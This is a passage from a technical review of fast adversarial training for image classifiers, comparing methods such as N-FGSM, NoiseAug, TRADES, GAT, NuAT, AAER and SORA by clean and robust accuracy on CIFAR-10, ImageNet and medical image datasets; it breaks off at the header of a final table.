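Quadrupling the noise at a step size of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by one point and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The step size matters much more. With the widest noise, increasing the step size from 6/255 to 10/255 lowered clean accuracy by 8 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.3 points.

Wider noise makes larger steps possible. A step of 10/255 caused a collapse with the narrowest noise but not with the two wider settings. A step of 12/255 needed noise wider than 8/255. Removing the noise led to collapse even with large steps, so the length of N-FGSM's perturbations does not explain its stability. The shape of the noise distribution seems unimportant, since normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation gave almost identical results.

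The default noise width of 2ε is therefore wider than necessary at ε = 8/255, and it lowers clean accuracy by about a percentage point. The extra width serves as a safety margin, but some settings need more than 2ε. De Jorge and colleagues increased the noise to 3ε on SVHN at 12/255, and to 4ε for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

Long training is a more serious weakness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and saw N-FGSM collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 18/255 or more, and on SVHN at 8/255 or more. ELLE did not collapse in any of their experiments. With WideResNet-28-10 on the long schedule, accuracy under PGD-20 was as follows:

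| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

The largest budget, 26/255, has little practical use, because even PGD-10 training of a ResNet-18 gave only 34.90% clean accuracy and 14.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. The SVHN result matters more because it was obtained at 8/255, a common budget.

### NoiseAug: GradAlign with most of it removed

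Niu and colleagues arrived at almost the same method as N-FGSM by simplifying GradAlign in three steps.

1. They compared predictions instead of gradients. This version, LogitAlign, attacks both the clean image and a noisy copy with FGSM, then penalises differences between the two predictions. It avoids double backpropagation and took about half as long as GradAlign.
2. They dropped the penalty and trained on both attacked images with the correct label. Giving more weight to the noisy copy made collapse less likely.
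3. They gave the noisy copy all the weight, so the clean copy was no longer needed.

The result, NoiseAug, adds noise to the image and then runs plain FGSM. It keeps the FGSM perturbation within the budget but lets the noise exceed it, so the main difference from N-FGSM is its wider default noise of 3ε. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, with training time relative to ordinary training.

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Relative time |
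|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | FGSM-RS | 84.50% | 42.86% | 2 |
| 8/255 | GradAlign | 80.68% | 43.76% | 8 |
| 8/255 | NoiseAug | 80.54% | 44.48% | 2 |
| 16/255 | GradAlign | 59.06% | 18.56% | 8 |
| 16/255 | NoiseAug | 59.18% | 21.24% | 2 |

NoiseAug's clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of GradAlign's at both budgets. Its robust accuracy was higher, and it took a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that GradAlign's gradient comparison is unnecessary at these budgets.

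Again, using less noise than the default of 3ε gives higher clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255, noise of up to ε gave 81.82% clean accuracy and 44.60% under AutoAttack. Tripling the noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points without improving robust accuracy, and at 4ε clean accuracy fell to 78.76% and robust accuracy to 43.46%. At ε = 16/255, noise of up to ε was too weak, and robust accuracy varied widely between runs. Noise of 2ε gave 62.10% clean and 20.46% robust accuracy, and raising it to the default lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points and increased robust accuracy by 0.8 points.

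### Does noise work by smoothing the loss?

More varied training images alone evidently don't explain why noise helps. Niu and colleagues tested three other kinds of augmentation at 16/255: Cutout, which blanks out part of an image; Mixup, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. All three networks still ended with 0% robust accuracy under PGD-50, whereas NoiseAug reached 29.40%.

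Of the four augmentations, only NoiseAug raised gradient alignment. It also raised alignment in ordinary training, where there is no attack and no collapse to avoid. This shows that noise itself makes the loss more linear, so the higher alignment is not just a consequence of avoiding collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found a noise-sensitive edge detector in a small network, but similar networks trained with NoiseAug or GradAlign did not develop such a filter.

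A standard approximation explains why noise should have this effect. If each colour value receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², then

average loss at x + η ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of ℓ at x)

Minimising the loss on noisy images therefore penalises upward curvature of the loss around each image. For uniform noise between −k and k, the variance σ² is k²/3, so doubling k makes this effect four times as strong. The approximation is rough when k is as large as 2ε, and it does not include the FGSM step.

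Noise could also work by disrupting a pattern in the perturbations that the network learns to recognise. Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute collapse to such learning, which they say is possible because FGSM's perturbations cover a limited range of directions. De Jorge and colleagues measured how many independent directions the perturbations of a single image covered over several epochs. Before any method had collapsed, N-FGSM's perturbations covered more directions than those of FGSM, FGSM-RS or PGD-10. This result fits the explanation, but adding random noise would increase the number of directions even if the explanation were wrong.

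GradAlign shows that keeping the loss linear can prevent collapse without changing the perturbations directly, so smoothing could account for the whole benefit of noise. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments with a simple network in which high local linearity seemed sufficient to prevent collapse but was not necessary. Testing whether noise also helps in another way would require adding noise while keeping the loss as non-linear as it is without noise, then checking whether training still collapses.

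### The price of a penalty in clean accuracy

The fairest way to measure how much a penalty lowers clean accuracy is to add it to training that is already stable. On CIFAR-10 at 6/255, where plain FGSM does not collapse, de Jorge and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 85.58% for FGSM, 85.67% for GradAlign and 84.72% for N-FGSM, with robust accuracy between 56% and 57% for all three. GradAlign, which uses a small weight at this budget, did not lower clean accuracy, while N-FGSM's noise lowered it by almost a percentage point.

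In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at 8/255, adding GradAlign to PGD-2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 0.7 points. When they varied GradAlign's weight, they tracked only robust accuracy, so their results do not show how quickly clean accuracy falls as the weight grows.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues added ELLE-A to N-FGSM, with the following results. The test attack is PGD-50 for ImageNet and AutoAttack for CIFAR-10.

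| Dataset, network and budget | N-FGSM, clean / robust | With ELLE-A, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 2/255 | 61.11% / 44.54% | 58.95% / 42.20% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 8/255 | 43.29% / 13.32% | 38.04% / 14.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 16/255 | 61.24% / 20.59% | 61.21% / 20.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 26/255 | 37.73% / 10.96% | 26.77% / 12.03% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 26/255 | 27.96% / 3.31% | 33.50% / 12.22% |

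The penalty raised both clean accuracy and robustness only in the last row, where N-FGSM had collapsed. In the second and fourth rows it raised robustness by little more than a point and lowered clean accuracy by 5 and 11 points, and on ImageNet at 2/255 it lowered both. Such a penalty is worth adding when training would otherwise collapse, but it can substantially lower clean accuracy when training is already stable.

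## Does keeping clean and perturbed predictions close preserve accuracy?

Keeping a network's predictions for clean and perturbed images close usually lowers clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255 that isolate such a consistency penalty, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by about two to five points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by three to six. The main exception is AAER, a penalty that has almost no effect unless the attack has failed. It left clean accuracy unchanged where training was already stable. These fast methods derive from TRADES, a multi-step method from 2019.

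### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Clean error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can push across the decision boundary. For example, one CIFAR-10 network had 81.72% clean and 50.64% robust accuracy. Its clean error was 18.28% and its boundary error 31.08%, which add up to a robust error of 49.36%.

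TRADES has one term in its loss for each part. With p(x) for the probabilities that the network gives the classes, the loss for an image x is

ℓ(x) + β · maximum over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most and doesn't use the true label, so TRADES can also apply the second term to unlabelled images. The attack has to start from a small random shift because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero.

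To see what the weight does, take one picture of a cat, two classes and three imaginary networks:

| Network | Cat probability, clean | Cat probability, perturbed | Clean loss | Divergence | Total, β = 0.1 | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 0.105 | 0.551 | **0.16** | 0.66 | 11.12 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.36 | **0.38** | 0.79 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.69** |

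With a weight of 0.1, the best network is A, which classifies the clean image with high confidence but gets the perturbed one wrong. With a weight of 1, it is B, which classifies both images correctly but with less confidence. With a weight of 20, it is C, which gives the same output for every image.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same exchange on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255:

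| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, robust accuracy improves steadily less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 gained less than half a point. On MNIST, an easier task, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

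TRADES with a small weight can still beat ordinary adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. On WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with a weight of 1 had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20, while the published PGD-trained network had 87.30% and 47.04%. With a weight of 6, TRADES had lower clean accuracy, at 84.92%, but higher accuracy under PGD-20, at 56.61%.

The penalty applies to every image, whereas boundary error counts only images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats an earlier criticism that, if the network misclassifies the clean image, the penalty still pulls the perturbed prediction towards the wrong answer.

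Cutting the TRADES attack to one step makes training faster but does not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) added this version to FGSM-RS and N-FGSM in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. FGSM-RS still collapsed at larger budgets, and N-FGSM lost the little robustness it had at 32/255. This is probably because the penalty constrains the network only at the image the attack finds. Once a single step no longer finds harmful images, the clean and perturbed predictions can be close while the network remains vulnerable to other perturbations.

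### GAT: a squared distance, also in the attack

Guided Adversarial Training, or GAT, uses the penalty to strengthen the one-step attack as well as to train the network. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, replaced the divergence with the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. On CIFAR-10, training runs as follows:

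```
δ = random noise, each value −ε/2 or +ε/2
g = gradient, with respect to δ, of
        ℓ(x + δ) + λ · ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²
δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
update the weights θ using
        ℓ(x) + λ · ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²
```

In the example above, the squared distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for network A and 0.02 for network B. This distance cannot exceed 2, while the divergence has no upper limit.

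In the attack, the extra term gives more weight to classes whose probabilities the random noise has already changed. This can move the step towards a nearby class that it would miss with the ordinary loss alone. Training leaves the term out of the attack on every second batch to keep the perturbations varied.

GAT's classification loss uses only the clean image, so all the robustness has to come from the penalty, which is therefore given a large weight. For a ResNet-18, the weight starts at 10 and rises to 40 for the last 15 of 100 epochs. Sriramanan and colleagues found that raising the starting weight lowered clean accuracy throughout. Robust accuracy rose until the starting weight reached 10 and then levelled off or fell, partly because the network classified fewer clean images correctly to begin with.

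Their ResNet-18 trained with GAT had 80.49% clean accuracy and 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.83% and 43.12% for FGSM-RS. On WideResNet-34-10, GAT scored higher on both, with 85.17% and 50.27% compared with 82.05% and 43.14%. They attribute the poor FGSM-RS result on the larger network to catastrophic overfitting, so that comparison does not show how the penalty affects clean accuracy when training avoids this failure.

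### NuAT: a whole batch at once

The same group's next method, NuAT, penalises the prediction changes of a whole batch together. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, arrange the changes in a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The loss is

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖∗

where P holds the predictions for the batch and ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures the amount of change in one independent direction. As in GAT, only the clean image enters the classification loss.

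For example, suppose a batch has two images and four classes, and the attack moves 0.3 of probability between two classes for each image.

- If both images move from class 1 to class 2, the rows of the matrix are the same. There is one non-zero singular value, 0.60, so the nuclear norm is 0.60.
- If one moves from class 1 to class 2 and the other from class 3 to class 4, there are two singular values of 0.42, and the nuclear norm is 0.85.

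The total squared distance is 0.36 in both cases, so GAT's penalty would be the same, but the nuclear norm is larger when the changes go in different directions. For a given total squared change, it is smallest when the changes are concentrated in a few directions, although Pan describes it as penalising such changes. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues prove in their paper's *Supplementary Material* that the nuclear norm is at least as large as the square root of the total squared change, so a small nuclear norm also limits the quantity that GAT penalises.

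NuAT can collapse at larger budgets, and its clean accuracy then rises. De Jorge and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with its default attack and with the attack from N-FGSM. The table lists these clean accuracies alongside those from their main N-FGSM experiments.

| Budget | NuAT | N-FGSM with NuAT's penalty | N-FGSM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 73.22% | 74.61% | 80.58% |
| 12/255 | 74.38% | 65.56% | 71.46% |
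| 16/255 | 80.10% | 52.79% | 63.18% |

In the first column, clean accuracy rises as the budget grows, whereas in robust training it falls. N-FGSM's noise prevented the collapse, and the penalty then usually improved robustness. But with the penalty, clean accuracy was six points lower than with N-FGSM alone at 8/255 and ten points lower at 16/255.

### Does it help to train on the clean image?

The evidence suggests that GAT and NuAT are not well suited to keeping clean accuracy, even though their classification loss uses clean images. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) added both their penalties to a stable one-step method that applies the classification loss to the perturbed image, and also ran GAT and NuAT. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs.

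| Image in classification loss | Penalty | Penalty in the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | None | – | 86.82% | 42.37% | 51 |
| Perturbed | Squared distance | No | 84.20% | 45.74% | 73 |
| Perturbed | Squared distance | Yes | 83.33% | 46.56% | 102 |
| Perturbed | Nuclear norm | No | 84.94% | 47.06% | 73 |
| Perturbed | Nuclear norm | Yes | 84.90% | 47.36% | 102 |
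| Clean (GAT) | Squared distance | Yes | 80.41% | 46.56% | 109 |
| Clean (NuAT) | Nuclear norm | Yes | 81.38% | 48.70% | 104 |

GAT had the same robust accuracy as the version that trains on perturbed images, but its clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower. NuAT's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower and its robust accuracy 1.3 points higher. Clean accuracy probably fell because, when the classification loss uses only clean images, the penalty must be strong enough to supply all the robustness, whereas a loss on perturbed images already supplies some. The penalty weights may also differ between the versions, so a test that changed only the images used in the classification loss would be better evidence.

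Using the penalty in the attack made little difference with the nuclear norm and took 29 minutes longer. With the squared distance, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points. Someone who wants to keep clean accuracy can leave the penalty out of the attack.

### FGSM-PGI: consistency with an earlier perturbation

FGSM-PGI, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, leaves the clean image out of the loss. They observed that two-step PGD is FGSM with a useful starting point. Two-step PGD did not collapse in their experiments, but it needs an extra gradient, so they reused perturbations from earlier in training, which require no new gradients. The starting point can come from the previous batch, from the same image in the previous epoch, or from a running total of that image's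 gradient signs over all epochs.

If δ₀ is this starting perturbation and δ the one after the FGSM step, the loss is

ℓ(x + δ) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

with λ = 10. The penalty asks for similar outputs at two perturbed versions of the image. Jia and colleagues tested the starting points with and without it. These are the CIFAR-10 results at the end of training:

| Starting point | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
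|---|---|---|---|
| Random (FGSM-RS) | No | 83.82% | 0.00% |
| Random | Yes | 84.41% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch | No | 86.57% | 42.08% |
| Previous batch | Yes | 83.09% | 47.17% |
| All epochs | No | 86.61% | 43.26% |
| All epochs | Yes | 81.72% | 49.00% |

Either component alone prevented the collapse. Where training was already stable, adding the penalty with the previous batch lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.1. With all epochs, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.7. The penalty also lengthened training from 51 to 73 minutes. Combining it with a random start is an attractive compromise that gets little discussion in the paper. Compared with the previous-batch version, this combination had 1.3 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points less robust accuracy, and it stores no old perturbations.

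Storing a perturbation for every ImageNet training image takes too much memory, so Jia and colleagues used the previous-batch version there. At 4/255, it reached 64.32% clean accuracy and 34.93% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 63.65% and 32.66% for FGSM-RS. The experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the new starting point.

Pan argues that a penalty should compare the perturbed image with the clean one, because the clean image is fixed and has a reliable label. A penalty tied to the attack's starting point, he argues, may teach the network to flatten only the direction that the attack uses. His results support this only for strong penalties. One run that used the starting point, with no clean image in the loss, reached 49.85% under AutoAttack, close to the 50.45% of his full method. Three runs with a heavier penalty and no clean image ended between 5% and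 8%. Including the clean image requires a third forward pass per batch.

### AAER: a penalty for failed attacks

An attack is supposed to raise the loss, but Lin and colleagues found that the FGSM step lowers it for a few training images. They called the resulting perturbed images abnormal adversarial examples. In an FGSM-RS run at 16/255, the number of these examples rose 19-fold in the epoch when robustness collapsed and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the next epoch. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

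Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, observed an extreme form of the same failure. After a collapse, when the network misclassified a clean image, the FGSM step usually moved that image into its correct class.

AAER penalises these failures. For a batch of m images, n of them abnormal, it adds to the loss on perturbed images

λ₁ · (n/m) · [λ₂ · D + λ₃ · max(V − V₀, 0)]

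D is the average fall in loss over the abnormal images. V is the average squared change in the model's outputs on those images between the noisy starting point and the final perturbation, and V₀ is the same average for the normal images. None of these terms includes the clean image.

The factor n/m keeps the penalty small in healthy training. With two abnormal images in a batch of 128 it is 0.016, and with none the penalty disappears. This explains the results on CIFAR-10, where the test attack is PGD-50 with ten restarts:

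| Budget | Base method | Without AAER, clean / robust | With AAER, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | FGSM-RS | 83.91% / 46.01% | 83.83% / 46.14% |
| 8/255 | N-FGSM | 80.48% / 47.91% | 80.56% / 48.31% |
| 16/255 | FGSM-RS | 66.54% / 0.00% | 64.56% / 23.87% |
| 16/255 | N-FGSM | 62.96% / 27.14% | 61.84% / 28.20% |

At 8/255, AAER changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points and robust accuracy very little, so it serves more to prevent collapse than to make a stable network more robust. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where some FGSM-RS runs collapsed, AAER with the same random start had 57.71% clean and 25.31% robust accuracy, compared with 55.05% and 27.87% for PGD-10 training.

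Clean accuracy was much lower without the restraining factor n/m. At 16/255, FGSM-RS trained with the penalty but without this factor reached 16.68% clean accuracy and 12.56% robust accuracy. When only D was removed, clean accuracy was 56.65% and robust accuracy was 23.29%. This robust accuracy was close to the full method's, but clean accuracy was eight points lower.

AAER adds only 0.2 seconds to an 11-second epoch because it reuses outputs that training already computed. Its drawback is that λ₂ and λ₃ need tuning. Lin and colleagues chose them separately for each budget, dataset and base method, with λ₂ ranging from 1.5 to 8.5 on CIFAR-10.

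### Softer labels

Training a model to make less confident predictions can also limit how sharply they change. Label smoothing does this by replacing the true class's target of 100% with 1 − s + s/K, where s is the smoothing level and K is the number of classes. Each of the other classes gets a target of s/K.

Pan's experiments used s = 0.4, which on CIFAR-10 sets a target of 64% for the true class and 4% for each other class. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives the true class 64%, whereas with ordinary labels it keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%. This helps keep the network from becoming so confident that the attack's gradient vanishes.

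Smoothing need not change clean accuracy, which depends only on which class has the highest probability. There is little published evidence on whether it does in fast training. Pan tried a smoothing level of 0.25 on CIFAR-100 in a single run, which reached 25.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan listed it among the changes that brought no improvement, but did not report its clean accuracy. Smoothing does not prevent collapse by itself, since the collapses Pan studied happened at a level of 0.4.

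LIET (Pan, Tang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) is designed to prevent collapse by removing the label information that FGSM perturbations may carry. In Pan's later comparison, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.99% on CIFAR-10 and 26.64% on CIFAR-100, among the best of the fast methods. That comparison doesn't include LIET's clean accuracy, so we can't use it to judge whether LIET preserves clean accuracy better than a consistency penalty. Gui and colleagues instead relax the labels as training proceeds, to reduce the influence of misclassified images.

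### The right strength depends on the dataset

A penalty weight that works on one dataset can ruin training on another. Pan combined both kinds of penalty in one loss:

ℓ(x) + (γ/B) · ‖Z(x) − Z(x + δ)‖∗ + m · ‖z(x) − z(x + δ)‖²

Here z is the network's raw class scores for one image, Z contains the scores for a batch of B images, and the weights γ and m increase steadily during training. The classification loss uses the clean image and smoothed labels. Raw scores can change by much more than probabilities, so these weights are not comparable with GAT's.

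On CIFAR-10, with γ = 4.0 and m = 2.5, four runs averaged 79.68% clean accuracy and 50.45% under AutoAttack. The same nuclear-norm weight failed on CIFAR-100:

| Nuclear-norm weight γ | Runs | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 25.70% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 22.44% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 26.57% |
| 1.25 | 4 | 27.15% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 27.12% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 25.45% |
| 4.0 | 1 | 11.20% |

The squared-distance weight m was 4.5 in the runs at γ = 1.0 and 1.25, and may have been different in others. At γ = 1.0, raising m from 2.5 to 4.5 accounted for about half a point of accuracy. The nuclear norm therefore adds at most a point or two on CIFAR-100 when its weight is right, and lowers accuracy by about 15 points when its weight is too high. The low result at γ = 0.5 does not fit a smooth curve, but it comes from a single run and could be chance. On Tiny-ImageNet, a weight of 4.0 gave 7.80%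 and a weight of 1.0 gave 20.47%.

Others ran into the same problem. *SORA* notes that NuAT's usual weight of 4 suits datasets with about ten classes but that training collapses on datasets with more classes, so it reduces the weight to 1.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. For a fixed total squared change, the nuclear norm is largest when the change is spread evenly over as many directions as possible, and there can be as many directions as classes. The norm can therefore reach √10, or about 3.2, times the square root of the total with ten classes, and 10 times with a hundred, so the same weight could act up to about three times as strongly on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Pan found his weights by trial and did not test this explanation. *THAT* (2021) argues that TRADES has a different difficulty with many classes, because its divergence then depends mostly on classes with almost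 no probability.

Pan published clean accuracy only for CIFAR-10, so his sweep does not show how much clean accuracy the better CIFAR-100 setting keeps. Clean accuracy would be a poor guide to the right weight in any case. When Jia and colleagues (2022) ran NuAT on CIFAR-100, it reached 59.62% clean accuracy, two points above PGD training, but only 11.55% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.48% for PGD training. NuAT still had 20.09% under PGD-50. The penalty had preserved clean accuracy but made the network look more robust under the simpler attack than it was.

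## Should the perturbation adapt to the model, the example or the stage of training?

Adaptive perturbations help most on datasets where the usual fixed step size makes training collapse. On CIFAR-10, where good fixed settings are known, they mostly raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. N-FGSM's results at different step sizes showed that a shorter fixed step does the same. An adaptive method is therefore worth the added complexity only if it achieves higher robust accuracy than a fixed step with similar clean accuracy.

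### Epsilon overfitting

Plain FGSM training always uses the same step length, so a network can learn to resist some step lengths and fail against others. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting. It shows up when FGSM attacks a collapsed network at several budgets. The table compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one with plain FGSM and the other with PGD-10.

| Test budget | FGSM-trained, accuracy under FGSM / PGD | PGD-10-trained, accuracy under FGSM / PGD |
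|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% / 0.19% | 70.87% / 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% / 0.04% | 64.14% / 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% / 0.04% | 50.86% / 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% / 0.07% | 40.66% / 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% / 0.04% | 31.47% / 16.96% |

The PGD-trained network misclassified more images as the step got longer. The collapsed network misclassified over 60% of images after a step of 3/255 but under 9% after a step of 5/255. Networks trained this way had about 84% clean accuracy, so the 5/255 step made images easier to classify than no attack. Training at larger budgets moved the peak in error to longer steps.

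A fixed length cannot be the whole cause of collapse, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used a single length when they trained on the corners of the perturbation box, and training stayed stable. *SORA* accounts for this by also attributing collapse to a lack of variety in direction.

FGSM-CKPT, a method from 2020, divides the FGSM step into equal fractions, runs the network on each, and trains on the one with the lowest accuracy. In the earlier example, where the loss changes by δ − 10δ² and FGSM steps to 0.1, quarter steps would find the peak at 0.05. But each fraction needs another forward pass, and the best length may lie between two of them.

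### SORA's step rule

SORA estimates a suitable length from gradients that training already computes. The attack needs the gradient g at the noisy image, and the weight update needs a backward pass at the perturbed image. Extending that second pass to the input gives another gradient, g′, at almost no cost. SORA then computes the ratio

r = (sum of sign(gⱼ) · g′ⱼ) / (sum of |gⱼ|)

which compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at its start. If the loss is linear, r is 1. If the slope has levelled off, r is 0, and if the step has gone past a peak, r is negative.

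For a quadratic loss with a peak ahead, the slope falls at a constant rate, so if a step of size α multiplies the slope by r, a step of size α/(1 − r) would have reached the peak. In the example, the slope is 1 − 20δ. A step of 0.1 takes it from 1 to −1, so r = −1 and the formula gives 0.1/2 = 0.05, which is the peak. A step of 0.02 takes the slope from 1 to 0.6, so r = 0.6 and the formula again gives 0.02/0.4 = 0.05.

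The rule that SORA uses in training is rougher:

α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v))

Here v is a running average of r that moves 5% of the way towards the newest value after each batch, so it takes about 14 batches to absorb half of a sudden change. If v reaches 1, the step size is 2ε. With ε = 8/255, the maximum is 16/255, and the rule works out as follows:

- At v = 0.9, the formula gives 0.2, or 51/255, so the maximum applies.
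- At v = 0.5, it gives 0.04, or about 10/255.
- At v = 0, it gives 0.02, or about 5/255.

The rule shortens the step only when v falls below about 0.68. It uses 0.02 in place of the size of the step actually taken, so the result is no longer the exact peak. In the example, the result after a step of 0.1 would be 0.01 instead of 0.05. The rule is better understood as a way to shorten steps when the loss becomes curved than as a way to find the strongest attack.

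The whole method treats each image x as follows:

```
η = random noise, each value uniform in [−ε, ε]
g = gradient of the loss at x + η, with respect to the input
a = random step sizes, one per colour value, uniform in [0, α*]
δ = η + a · sign(g)
update the weights θ using the loss at x + δ, keeping the input gradient g′
update v and α* for the next batch
```

At the maximum, the average step is 8/255, the same as in N-FGSM. Like N-FGSM, SORA doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget. If the noise and the step direction are independent, the perturbation has a root-mean-square length of about 10.3/255, compared with 12.2/255 for N-FGSM.

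The step size comes from earlier batches, so it is useful only if the loss becomes curved throughout the dataset and not too suddenly. One FGSM run supports this, as the cosine between g and g′, which *SORA* calls PertAlign, began to fall around batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign's measure fell at about the same time, but computing it takes extra passes.

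### SORA's accuracy

SORA's advantage is largest on PathMNIST, a set of about 107,000 small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The table also includes ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a PreActResNet-18.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.80% / 0.00% | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
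| N-FGSM | 79.05% / 43.95% | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 79.38% / 43.96% | 81.43% / 1.89% | 48.26% / 17.18% |
| ELLE | 83.74% / 40.63% | 79.80% / 34.60% | – |
| SORA | 79.90% / 43.83% | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |
| PGD-2 | 83.78% / 42.30% | 83.49% / 40.84% | – |
| PGD-10 | 79.37% / 46.15% | 77.62% / 50.70% | – |

On PathMNIST and ImageNet-100, SORA beat the other one-step methods in the table on both measures, though the ImageNet-100 results come from a single run. Multi-step training was still much more robust on PathMNIST. PGD-2, which needs only one more gradient pass per batch, had 5.3 points higher robust accuracy than SORA and 1.4 points lower clean accuracy.

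On CIFAR-10, SORA and N-FGSM were within a point of each other. Except in a few early batches, SORA's step size stayed at its maximum, so there was almost no adaptation. The maximum itself then decides the balance between clean and robust accuracy:

| Maximum step size | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5ε | 83.97% | 45.70% |
| 2ε | 79.84% | 48.70% |
| 2.5ε | 75.87% | 49.36% |

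Someone who cares about clean accuracy could reasonably choose 1.5ε, which gains 4.1 points for a loss of 3.0.

The PathMNIST comparison favours SORA because its constants came from experiments on that dataset, while N-FGSM kept its default settings. Changing one of SORA's constants from 0.02 to 0.05 raised clean accuracy from 84.69% to 90.42% but lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 19.90%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its clean accuracy to 85.16% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08%. SORA had 43.56% under the same attack, so much of the gap came from a fixed step that was too long for this dataset. The half-step version might score well below 37.08% under AutoAttack, since the default version scored 18.84% under PGD-10 but 1.90% under AutoAttack.

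TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, is a fairer test because nobody tuned SORA's settings for it. At a budget of 3/255, SORA had 58.86% clean accuracy and 47.06% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.47% and 48.15% for N-FGSM. SORA also traded robustness for clean accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it had 54.59% clean and 14.31% robust accuracy, compared with 48.47% and 16.58% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, at the larger training budget of 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's and its accuracy under PGD-10 was 2.1 points lower. SORA's main benefit is that the same settings avoided collapse on every dataset tested, but it does not reliably improve both clean and robust accuracy where N-FGSM already works.

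Removing parts of SORA on PathMNIST shows how misleading clean accuracy can be:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|
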